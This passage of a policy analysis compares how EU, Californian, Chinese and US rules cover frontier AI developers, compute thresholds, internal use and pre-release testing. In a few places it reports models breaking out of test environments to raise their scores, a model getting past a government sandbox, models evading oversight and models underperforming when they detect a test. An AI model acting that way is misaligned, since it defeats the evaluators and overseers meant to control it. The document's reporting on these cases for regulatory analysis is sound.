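The Framework's grading has an advantage over a compute threshold because it starts with where people use a model, which Newsom complained that SB 1047 ignored. But two assessors can grade the same model differently, and a developer cannot work out a model's grade from its own records the way it can work out training FLOP.

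### Territorial reach

The AI Act applies to providers anywhere in the world that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether through paid access or a free download. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative there, with an exception for some open models without systemic risk. If a developer's terms clearly exclude use in the EU and another company builds the model into a product for the EU market, the guidelines treat that second company as the model's provider, so that a company covered by the Act still has the provider's duties.

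SB 53 has no comparable clause. It is not limited to companies based in California, and it does not define what link with the state a developer elsewhere must have. This makes no practical difference to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which are based in California. A court might have to decide whether the law covers a Chinese or French developer with Californian customers, and Californian courts generally presume that state statutes do not govern conduct wholly outside the state. Brookings nevertheless treats the law as, in effect, a national standard. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* names the EU's rules for general-purpose models as SB 53's closest counterpart and advises companies to consider the two together.

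China's Interim Measures cover companies that serve the public in mainland China, including foreign ones, and the CAC can have other agencies block a foreign service that breaks the rules. The Measures don't cover a Chinese company that serves only foreign customers. EU rules similarly don't cover models that European companies sell only abroad. SB 53 has no exemption for foreign sales, so American companies have less room to avoid regulation by selling only abroad.

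### Models used only inside the developer

A developer can use its best model internally for months before any outsider sees it, for instance to write software or run experiments on the next model. SB 53 expressly covers this use. Its compute test applies whether or not a model is released, and a large frontier developer must address internal use in its safety framework, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also send Cal OES regular summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use.

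In the EU, the duties depend on a model being placed on the market, and Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before then. Under Recital 97, a model also counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into its own product. The recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The AI Office could cite that last provision to argue that the duties cover systemic-risk models used only internally, and a provider could respond that a recital cannot extend the Act's articles. The dispute matters most for models that a company never intends to release. If a company plans a European release, the notification duty and the Code's risk assessments begin during development.

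China's exemption is the widest. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The measures therefore don't cover an unreleased model's training, tests of its skill at hacking or biology, its use as an agent on the company's network, or the protection of its parameters against theft. General laws on cybersecurity and data still apply. Zhao notes that if the company later launches a public service, regulators can review the training data, annotation and algorithms. That review would come too late to prevent harm from earlier internal use.

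The omission fits poorly with version 3.0 of the Framework, where TC260 cites models that broke out of test environments to improve their scores. Models can do this before they are launched. The Framework recommends, but does not require, that developers validate safety during training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside laboratories, with employee-level access, while a model is in development. Neither Chinese nor American rules require this, according to Zhao.

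Internal use will matter more if AI systems take over AI research. Scott Singer and colleagues warn in the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* that California will have to respond to the new problems of recursive self-improvement, which would occur mainly in models that customers have not yet used. California's law is clearly ahead in covering internal use, though much of the information it collects will be the companies' own summaries.

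### Nine developers against the triggers

Developers seldom publish the training compute of their newest models, so any table of the models each regime covers depends on old disclosures and outside estimates. Epoch AI, a research group, makes the best-known estimates from published details, hardware, training time and performance. In June 2025, Epoch had counted more than 30 models above the EU's threshold. The Carnegie Endowment reported that October that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations.

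Training compute for DeepSeek's V3 (December 2024) and Moonshot's Kimi K2 (July 2025) can be estimated from the developers' own figures, at six operations per parameter per token. Both are "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the calculation counts only those active parameters. V3 had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which gives 6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Kimi K2 had 32 billion and 15.5 trillion, which gives about 3.0 × 10^24. Both totals are below a third of the EU's threshold, before counting reinforcement learning.

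| Developer | EU: above 10^25 FLOP | SB 53: above 10^26 | SB 53: 2025 revenue above $500 million | China: public service on the mainland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, by estimate since GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25) | Very probably, since GPT-4.5 | Yes, many billions | No |
| Anthropic | Yes, by estimate | Probably; exact figure unknown | Yes, billions | No |
| Google | Yes, by estimate since 2023 | Probably; exact figure unknown | Yes, about $400 billion for its parent Alphabet | No |
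| Meta | Yes, by its own figure (3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1) | Probably for its 2026 models; unknown | Yes, about $200 billion | No |
| xAI | Yes, by estimate | Yes, by estimate (Grok 3, 4 to 5 × 10^26) | Yes, with the social network X | No |
| Mistral | Probably (Mistral Large 2, about 2 × 10^25) | Unknown, probably not | Probably not | None known |
| DeepSeek | V3 no; later models unknown | V3 no; later models unknown | Unknown | Yes |
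| Moonshot | Kimi K2 no; Kimi K3 unknown | Kimi K2 no; Kimi K3 unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Alibaba | Unknown for its largest models | Unknown | Yes, more than $100 billion for the group | Yes |

The five American companies meet, or very probably meet, the tests in both Europe and California. China's Interim Measures do not apply to them because they offer no public AI service on the Chinese mainland. The three Chinese companies are certain to face Chinese rules, but whether they also face the heavier Western duties depends on numbers that only they know.

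The French company Mistral is the most likely of the nine to change columns. Press reports in early 2026 put its annualized revenue at around $400 million and growing fast. SB 53's revenue threshold applies to the preceding calendar year, so strong revenue in 2026 would put Mistral above it in 2027. The heavier duties would then apply if it had also trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

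DeepSeek's revenue cell is uncertain for a legal reason as well as a factual one. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer, whose income would count if the two companies are under common control. Alibaba has been a large minority investor in Moonshot, but a minority stake does not by itself amount to control, so Alibaba's revenue need not make Moonshot a large developer.

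In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the sandbox, or sealed test environment, of the UK's AI Security Institute, researchers told Reuters in a story that The Standard carried. The model's training compute is unknown. If it was less than 10^25 FLOP, Moonshot has no automatic duty to notify the European Commission. The Commission could still designate the model because of its capabilities, whereas California has no such power and would have to change its law to cover it.

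### Compute as a proxy for danger

Compute thresholds have practical advantages. Developers can estimate the compute a model will use before training, when the model can't yet be tested, and investigators can later check the figure against chips, running time and electricity bills. More compute produces more capable models on average, as each generation since GPT-3 has shown. A high threshold also excludes almost all developers, and a university laboratory can tell without legal advice that it falls below the threshold because it has not spent tens of millions of dollars on a training run.

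But the number of operations needed to reach a given level of skill keeps falling. Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that it had halved about every eight months for language models. V3, for example, outperformed the original GPT-4 on standard tests with about a sixth of the estimated compute. At the rate Epoch estimated, a level of skill that took 10^26 operations at the start of 2026 would take 10^25 about 27 months later, in the spring of 2028, and SB 53 would no longer reach a new developer that matched it.

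Distillation is a more direct way around the compute threshold. A developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher" model, and the student acquires much of the teacher's skill. Suppose the teacher took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and the student 10^24. SB 53 covers the teacher, but its definition does not clearly add the teacher's training to the student's, so the student probably falls outside the law even if it is nearly as good at finding software flaws. The EU guidelines count the computation used to generate training data, but that is usually small compared with the computation used to train the teacher. New York's original $5 million rule for smaller models was aimed at this gap, since it applied to models distilled from larger ones.

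The SB 53 and EU totals don't include compute used after training. A company can therefore improve a model's results without raising its total by letting it reason about a problem for an hour instead of a minute, giving it better tools, or setting hundreds of copies to work on parts of the same attack. Both totals do include reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress in reasoning. Epoch estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training compute than the older and weaker GPT-4.5, largely because OpenAI had concentrated on reinforcement learning. By that estimate, ranking the two models by training compute would put the weaker one first.

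Companies' own policies mostly use capability instead. Google DeepMind (2025) applies its strongest precautions at "critical capability levels", where a model could do severe harm without further safeguards. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels to notice less extreme risks sooner. DeepSeek published a policy with three levels in December 2026, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. Level one covers models weaker than the strongest open-weight model, level two covers those that match or beat it, and level three covers those at or beyond the global frontier.

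Regulators care most about a model's capabilities, but capability makes a poor first trigger because nobody can test a model until it is built, and the developer usually runs the tests. Outside measurement is improving. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in August 2026 that the risk indices on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. DeepSeek's levels have a further problem because they are relative to other models. A model at level three in 2026 could drop to level one by 2028 because others had overtaken it, even if its knowledge of pathogens had not changed.

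The objections to compute are therefore most serious for a law that relies on the number alone. The EU uses 10^25 FLOP to decide which developers to question first, but developers can rebut the classification and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. Because its threshold is lower than SB 53's, the EU covers more companies each year, and the AI Office has more work sorting them. SB 53 is simpler and narrower, with no way to cover a dangerous model below 10^26 operations or exempt a harmless one above it.

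Orrick notes that more models could cross California's threshold as computing gets cheaper, and that the law requires the California Department of Technology to assess such developments every year. The department can only recommend new definitions, which the legislature would then have to pass. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

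In the same report, published in November 2026, Singer and colleagues write that the choice of which companies these laws should cover will shape how California manages AI risk for years, as will the detail of safety frameworks and the sorting of incident reports. Their reasoning about evidence supports dropping the revenue test for the most compute-intensive models. The law relies on companies because they hold most of the technical knowledge, and a laboratory with a frontier model and no revenue holds as much of it as a rich one. The change would bring such laboratories in without burdening small firms, few of which can afford 10^26 operations. Distilled models are harder to include, because any compute threshold low enough to catch them would also catch many harmless ones. A power to designate models by capability, like the Commission's, would suit them better than a lower threshold.

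## Which rules bind and which only guide

TC260 wrote the Governance Framework for practically every AI developer in China, but following it is voluntary. Companies covered by SB 53 face civil penalties if they ignore it, though it covers only a few.

Whether a text is binding depends on who issued it and under what power. Statutes are binding, and so are rules that an agency makes under a statute. Technical standards, which specify how a product should perform, are binding only if the law makes them mandatory. Codes, guidance and pledges are not binding on their own, though a regulator may still give them weight. The table ranks the main instruments from strongest to weakest, as of early December 2026.

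| Legal form | China | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Cybersecurity Law, as amended | AI Act | SB 53 and other state laws; no federal statute |
| Rules or orders of the executive | Interim Measures (2023); rules on human-like AI services (2026) | Commission acts that amend or implement the AI Act | Executive Order 14409, which binds federal agencies only |
| Mandatory standard | Agent safety standard, in preparation | None | None |
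| Recommended standard | Safety requirements for generative AI services; standards for connecting agents | Harmonised standards, once published | None specific to frontier models |
| Officially recognised code | None | Code of Practice | None |
| Guidance or policy | Governance Framework 3.0; May 2026 policy on agents | Commission guidelines (July 2025) | Voluntary federal framework under Executive Order 14409 |
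| Pledge | Industry pact on agents (November 2026) | None | White House Accord |

### China: a statute for the state and a yardstick for companies

China has no general AI law yet, and the statute closest to the subject is the Cybersecurity Law. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, amended it in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The new Article 20 commits the state to support AI research, build up training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. These duties fall on the state, so a developer cannot breach the article, but it gives regulators a statutory basis for further rules.

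Companies' binding duties come mostly from ministries, through rules such as the Interim Measures of 2023. In April 2026, the CAC and four other departments also issued rules on AI services that imitate human interaction. These rules require security assessments and algorithm filings, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*.

The Governance Framework ranks well below these rules. It isn't even a recommended national standard, and the law firm Haynes Boone described the first version as non-binding guidance (*China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark, 2024) sets out its contents). Shortly after version 3.0 came out, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng was asked on state television how a document that is not a mandatory law could change what companies do. He answered that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies,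 that companies should therefore meet it voluntarily, and that those that do will earn more trust from customers (CCTV News, *人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026).

Wen is an academic and does not speak for the CAC, but his account is consistent with the CAC's role in guiding the committee that drafted the Framework. However, the yardstick matters only when officials have occasion to use it, mainly during filing. A laboratory that keeps its best model internal may never have to file.

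### How Chinese guidance hardens

China's basic safety requirements for generative AI services gained force without becoming law. TC260 issued them as a technical document in February 2024. Providers used the document to carry out the security assessment they needed for filing, so those that ignored it risked not being allowed to launch. In April 2025 the government published a revised version as a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654. The "T" means the standard is voluntary, but companies that must complete filing have little real choice about following it.

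Sheehan and Singer read version 2.0 of the Framework as a roadmap for standards of this kind. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told state television that users and security firms could write group standards, which trade associations issue, and that some of these could become industry or national standards (CCTV News, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026).

AI agents are now going through the same process, faster. On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry, MIIT, jointly issued a policy on agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The policy is a set of "implementation opinions", which ministries use to set policy and which normally carry no penalties. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* calls it a set of regulations, which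 overstates its present force. But the policy does announce binding rules for high-risk sectors such as healthcare and public safety, which will face mandatory standards, filing and product recalls, while low-risk sectors will regulate themselves.

In June China's market regulator published seven national standards on how agents identify themselves, communicate and use tools. These are GB/Z standards, which are only for guidance, as etnet's *【ＡＩ】智能體互聯國家標準應用推進，首批智能體身份碼完成發放* (2026) reports. By late July more than 2,000 agents had received the traceable identity codes that the standards describe. The regulator plans to make the standards on these codes mandatory in due course, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】智能體互聯國家標準發布，小米、快手等企業參與編制* (2026). On 29 July TC260 began consulting on a further draft, which recommends safeguards such as access control for agents that interact with each other or with outside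 tools (MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026)).

The planned mandatory standard would go furthest. In July the national standards administration approved a project called "Basic Requirements for the Safety of Agent Applications" (20263116-Q-252, where "Q" means mandatory). The state telecoms company China Mobile, an electronics standards institute and the national cyber emergency centre lead the drafting, and the central cyberspace office oversees the project. According to *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (宜, 2026), the standard will turn broad safety limits into requirements that testers can check and give regulators a legal basis for supervision and market access. Under China's Standardisation Law, nobody may sell a product or provide a service that fails a mandatory standard. The project has not yet produced a binding text.

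In November MIIT used a quicker method. Phones, tablets and wearable devices need a licence to connect to China's public networks, and MIIT decided that devices with a preinstalled agent must pass checks on that agent during the licence tests. Its notice adds that these agents should carry a unique identity code, with reference to the GB/Z standards (ITHome's *工信部加强智能体终端设备进网管理，规范终端与智能体适配* lists the terms). The wording on codes is softer than the wording on tests, but manufacturers waiting for a licence are unlikely to object, so within five months of publication a standard meant only as guidance had come close to being a condition of sale.

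This system also includes pledges. On 4 November, 20 organisations including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba launched a self-discipline pact on agents that includes risk assessment, monitoring and a cut-off mechanism for abnormal behaviour, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026). The cut-off resembles the "circuit breakers" in version 2.0 of the Framework. The state research institute that led the pact presents it as carrying out the May policy's call for stronger self-regulation, according to ITHome's *华为、阿里、腾讯、小米、百度、火山引擎等 20 家单位共同起草发布《智能体发展自律公约》*. The pact is therefore less independent of the government than voluntary industry pledges usually are.

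A new national plan for digital development up to 2030 points the same way. Legal Daily's *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (2026) noted on 4 December that the Party's top body for cyberspace policy has called for a better filing system for generative AI and for agents to be assessed and filed. If the CAC carries this out, agents will go through the same kind of review that gave the generative AI requirements their force.

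So far, guidance is becoming binding for some risks and not others. The planned agent standard covers products offered to the public, and the report on its approval mentions leaked information, uncontrolled permissions, misused tools and agents that stray from their users' intentions. The last of these is relevant to loss of control, so the standard could have some value against catastrophic risk. It would not cover agents that a laboratory uses only for its own research, and nothing comparable is under way for the Framework's warnings about biological and chemical weapons.

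### The EU: a binding Act and an optional Code

The AI Act binds companies directly, without national legislation. Its duties for models with systemic risk apply to every provider of such a model in the EU, whatever the provider has signed.

Signing the Code of Practice is optional. Independent experts drafted it, and on 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, confirmed that it was an adequate way to meet the Act's duties. Articles 53 and 55 let providers rely on the Code until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that meets a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers. The Code gives no such presumption, but it offers signatories a method that the regulator has accepted in advance, and the Commission has promised to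 focus its supervision of them on whether they follow the Code.

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included about two dozen companies, with most of the leading American developers but none of the leading Chinese ones. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act.

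A provider that does not sign the Code must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission assesses. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a gap analysis, in which the provider compares its measures with those in the Code and explains the differences. They also warn that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and access, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. A provider's commitments under the Code can also count in its favour if the Commission sets a fine.

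A company that compares itself with the Code to satisfy the Commission is in a position similar to the one Wen describes, where the regulator judges companies by an optional text. But European officials use the Code to assess compliance with duties that Parliament and the Council wrote into the Act, and those duties cover the same catastrophic risks. If Kaplan is right that the Code demands more than the Act, Meta can do less than the Code asks and defend its choice in the EU's courts. A Chinese company has no comparable statutory duty on catastrophic risk to test an official's request against.

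### The United States: the company's own promises

SB 53 turns a company's voluntary policy into a legal obligation. A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover, such as how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces risks and uses outside evaluators. The company decides where to set the thresholds, which tests to run and what result should stop a release, and the state can enforce those decisions.

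This gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, because a promise to test "as appropriate" creates hardly any liability compared with a firm promise to run a certain test before every release. SB 53 limits this somewhat. A framework that never explained how the company sets its thresholds would arguably fail the duty to describe them, and large developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply. Publication also lets rivals, journalists and customers compare frameworks. But the law sets no minimum level of safety, so one company can test far less than another and both can still comply fully.

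The main US federal text on frontier models is President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 30 days to strengthen the defence of government networks and to set up, with the AI industry, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

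The order does not require companies to do anything. A developer may ask the government whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners, and help choose which partners get early access. Under Section 3, none of this authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release. An earlier version set a 90-day window, which the White House cut after industry objected, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026).

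The NSA tests a model's capabilities directly instead of counting training compute. But it tests only cyber capabilities, so a model would not qualify on the ground that it could help design a pathogen. The threshold is also classified. On 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework itself (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without it, outsiders cannot tell what a participating company has agreed to do.

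*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but notes that it creates NSA benchmarks and a government-run review window. A later administration or Congress could make these compulsory more easily than build them from nothing. The government also has binding powers. Ten days after the order, Anthropic shut off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all users. The government had directed it to suspend access for foreign nationals, because of concern that people could get round the models' safeguards, and Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time. Slaughter and May report that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, though limits on Mythos remained for organisations outside the US. The directive was an export control aimed at one company, and it forced a faster change than any published safety rule in the three jurisdictions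 has.

The White House Accord of 29 September is a pledge. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Trump, and each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking other systems;
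- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes problems.

The accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a single test method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), though the companies are to meet and develop standards together. Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, more bluntly summarized the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

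A public promise can have indirect legal effects. The Federal Trade Commission acts against deceptive business practices, so a company that advertised an independent audit it never had might face a case. A company that openly abandoned its audits would not, because the case would punish the false claim. The signatories also allowed that it may make sense to write the accord's steps into law as the technology develops, in text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

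### One skipped test

Suppose a developer plans to test whether its new model could help someone make CBRN weapons. The test would delay the launch by three weeks and a competitor is about to release its own model, so the company launches without testing. Nobody is harmed. The model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and the company earns billions of dollars a year, so they exceed every threshold in Europe and California.

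In the EU the company has probably broken the AI Act, whether or not it had planned the test. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to assess and reduce the risks. A signatory has also departed from the Code, which requires it always to assess CBRN risk, but only the breach of the Act is a legal one. A non-signatory has the same duty under the Act and must persuade the Commission that it complied some other way. Either company's best defence would be evidence from a very similar earlier model that it had tested thoroughly. The Code allows signatories to rely on such evidence under certain conditions.

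In California, if a company's published framework commits it to a CBRN test before each release, skipping the test breaks its duty to follow the framework. If the test was only on an internal schedule, the company has probably broken no rule, provided that its public report on the model doesn't imply that the test took place. The company could also weaken its framework before the release. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so the public might learn of the weaker commitment only after the model was out.

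No federal rule prevents this. The benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is for cyber capabilities, and participation is voluntary. If the company signed the White House Accord, it has arguably broken its promise to monitor biosecurity and chemical threats, though the accord doesn't require any particular test before release, and its examples leave out nuclear and radiological weapons.

A Chinese developer would have to complete a security assessment and filing before releasing the same model as a public chatbot. The recommended standard for that assessment lists 31 risks, mostly concerning political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and personal rights. Help with CBRN weapons is not among them, so the company could skip the CBRN test and complete its filing without breaking a binding rule. An official who used the Governance Framework to judge the filing might still ask why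 the company had ignored the Framework's warnings about weapons knowledge. If the company offered the model only abroad, it would not have to file, and officials would not have that opportunity to ask.

The company's own safety policy would not change the result. SB 53 makes documents like DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 enforceable in California, but China has no equivalent rule requiring developers to follow them. If the chatbot later explained to a user how to make a nerve agent, the company could be penalized for that answer under the content rules and perhaps criminal law, but not for failing to run the test.

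## What developers must do before and after release

Suppose the company that skipped its CBRN test follows every rule with its next model. It trains the model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, uses it internally for several months, and then sells access from its own servers to customers in Europe and California, keeping the parameters private. Its European duties start with the training run, while in California it mostly has to publish documents or send them to the state. A Chinese developer with a similar model would face its most important test shortly before launch, and that test would mainly cover the content of the model's answers.

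### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act gives providers of models with systemic risk four duties:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- track, document and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

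The article does not list tests, set pass marks or define an acceptable level of risk. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice gives signatories a procedure, and METR's template shows how a company could turn that chapter into a working policy.

The company must first complete a safety framework, within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release. The framework sets out tiers of risk, normally defined by measurable capabilities, and the safeguards each tier requires. At least one tier must be beyond what the company's models can already do, and the company must estimate when its models will reach that tier. The AI Office receives the full text, but the public might see only a summary.

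Risk assessment then runs alongside training, because the Commission considers a model's life to begin with the main training run. The company runs lighter, often automated tests at trigger points it chooses, without having to repeat its full assessment each time. In METR's template, these points include each doubling of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), the end of each later training stage, and just before the model gets new tools or a new team gets access to it.

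Next the company identifies the risks to study. The Code makes four compulsory. METR's template also covers others, such as the concentration of power, and its selection criteria include how fast the harm would happen and how hard it would be to repair. For each selected risk, the company writes step-by-step scenarios of how the harm could happen. A biological scenario might involve a chemistry graduate who can find a published method but cannot work out why it keeps failing. Testers would then measure how much the model helps with failed experiments, which a quiz on textbook biology would not test.

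Evaluation can combine question sets, simulated tasks and human uplift studies, in which one group attempts a task with the model's help and another without it. Testers can easily underestimate a model because it may refuse questions it could answer, lack software a real attacker would give it, or perform worse when it detects a test. The Code therefore requires serious efforts to draw out the model's full abilities, and suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

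The company must also bring in independent external evaluators unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could matter a good deal because few organisations can test for weapons knowledge.

The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. METR's template has a cyber tier for models that could carry out damaging attacks on their own at no more than the cost of hiring human experts. METR measures this as a 50% success rate on hacking challenges that take a median expert eight hours. If the new model succeeds 35% of the time, it falls short of the tier, but the Code requires a safety margin because the testers may have missed some of its ability and later tools may improve it. With a margin of 20 percentage points, the company would treat the model as having reached the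 tier.

Under the template, before developing a model that reaches this tier, a company needs security good enough to stop most attackers from stealing the parameters. Before release, it must check the identity of customers who want the advanced hacking capabilities. If the safeguards don't bring the risk down to an acceptable level, a signatory may not go ahead. It has to restrict the model, improve the safeguards and assess the risk again, or keep the model off the market. The Code doesn't prescribe the tier, margin or safeguards in this example, which are all METR's or hypothetical. Another company could set its cyber tier at 40-hour challenges.

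The Code also does not specify who inside a company makes the final decision on releasing a model. It requires signatories to assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level and to give the people responsible enough staff, money, computing power and information, according to *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's comparison shows that Anthropic's May 2025 policy left release decisions to the chief executive and the officer in charge of that policy. The Code permits this arrangement, even though a chief executive is also responsible for revenue.

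The safeguards have to cover misuse and theft. The safeguards METR lists against misuse include filtering the training data, giving access in stages, and keeping the model's written reasoning readable so that staff can monitor it. To guard against theft, the company has to specify which attackers it means to stop, including its own employees. A model weaker than some open-weight model is exempt from the security measures, because a thief could already download a better one.

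By the release date, the company must send the AI Office a report describing the model, the evaluations, the external testers' findings and the safeguards. The report must also explain why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would change that conclusion. A signatory acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim one. The company can release the model without the AI Office's approval, so customers may be using it before any official has read the company's reasoning.

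After release, the company monitors the model and gives outside evaluators free access to it, including a version with minimal safeguards. It repeats the full assessment after any material change, and at least every six months for its most capable models. It can skip the six-month assessment if the model and its uses have not changed, if a more capable replacement will arrive within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

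### The Californian documents

SB 53 requires the company to describe much the same work, but it does not prescribe how to do it. The published framework must explain how the company:

- takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice;
- sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
- chooses safeguards in response to the results;
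- reviews those results before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- decides when to update the framework;
- protects unreleased parameters against theft;
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- makes sure that its own staff carry out the framework;
- manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including models that get around oversight.

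In California, the company must review its framework at least once a year. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must explain the nature of the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The public therefore sees more of the framework than the EU Code guarantees, but the state regulator sees less than European officials, who can routinely read the unredacted version.

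While the company uses the model internally, it sends Cal OES summaries of its assessments of the risk from that use. It does this every three months unless it chooses another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. This gives California some warning about a model that the public has never heard of, though the company decides what to assess.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it releases a model. The report must give basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. Many companies already publish a "system card" with each model, and they can include this information there.

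The ban on materially false or misleading statements covers claims about catastrophic risk as well as about compliance with the framework. The company would break it if it found that its model gave expert help with a nerve agent but reported no significant weapons risk. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt, so a company that missed the danger because its tests were poor would probably not break the ban.

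SB 53 relies on employees to reveal results that a company conceals from a regulator who reads only its summaries. It protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. It also may not use contracts to prevent these reports. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

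The protection leaves out people who might well notice a problem, such as a contractor or an engineer on the sales team, who have to depend on California's general whistleblower law. A whistleblowing policy also does little if employees expect to be sued for speaking up. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found Meta's policy reasonable, but thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

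### Additions in New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require a framework and release report that closely resemble California's. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Hochul's deal removed that ban. The act now goes beyond California's SB 53 mostly by giving the state a stronger role. Large developers must file a statement of their identity and ownership with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the office can make further rules. The deadline for reporting incidents is also shorter than California's.

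Illinois also requires annual independent audits, starting in 2028, to check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. If a framework commits the company to a CBRN test before each release, an auditor can ask for the test records and find that one is missing. Under California's SB 53, an official would first need a reason to suspect the omission. Audits add much less when a framework contains only vague promises, because the auditor has no specific commitment to compare the records with.

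### China: testing the answers

TC260's 2024 technical document on generative AI services describes how a provider carries out the security assessment for filing, in more numerical detail than the Code or SB 53. The provider manually checks a sample of at least 4,000 training data items, at least 96% of which must be acceptable. It then writes at least 2,000 test questions covering the 31 risks on the official list and tests the model on a random sample of at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must pass.

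The provider also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. Another 500 questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of these, so a chatbot that avoided politics altogether would fail. The provider sends its results, test questions and list of banned keywords to the provincial cyberspace office, and officials can try the model themselves before the CAC completes the filing.

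These tests produce a measurement that officials can repeat, but they suit content control far better than catastrophic risk. A service that breaks the content rules in one answer out of ten may be tolerable, because reading an illegal article does limited damage. A model that gave a would-be poisoner correct instructions that often would be extremely dangerous. The tests also use short questions and answers, so they would provide little evidence about an agent that spends hours breaking into a network.

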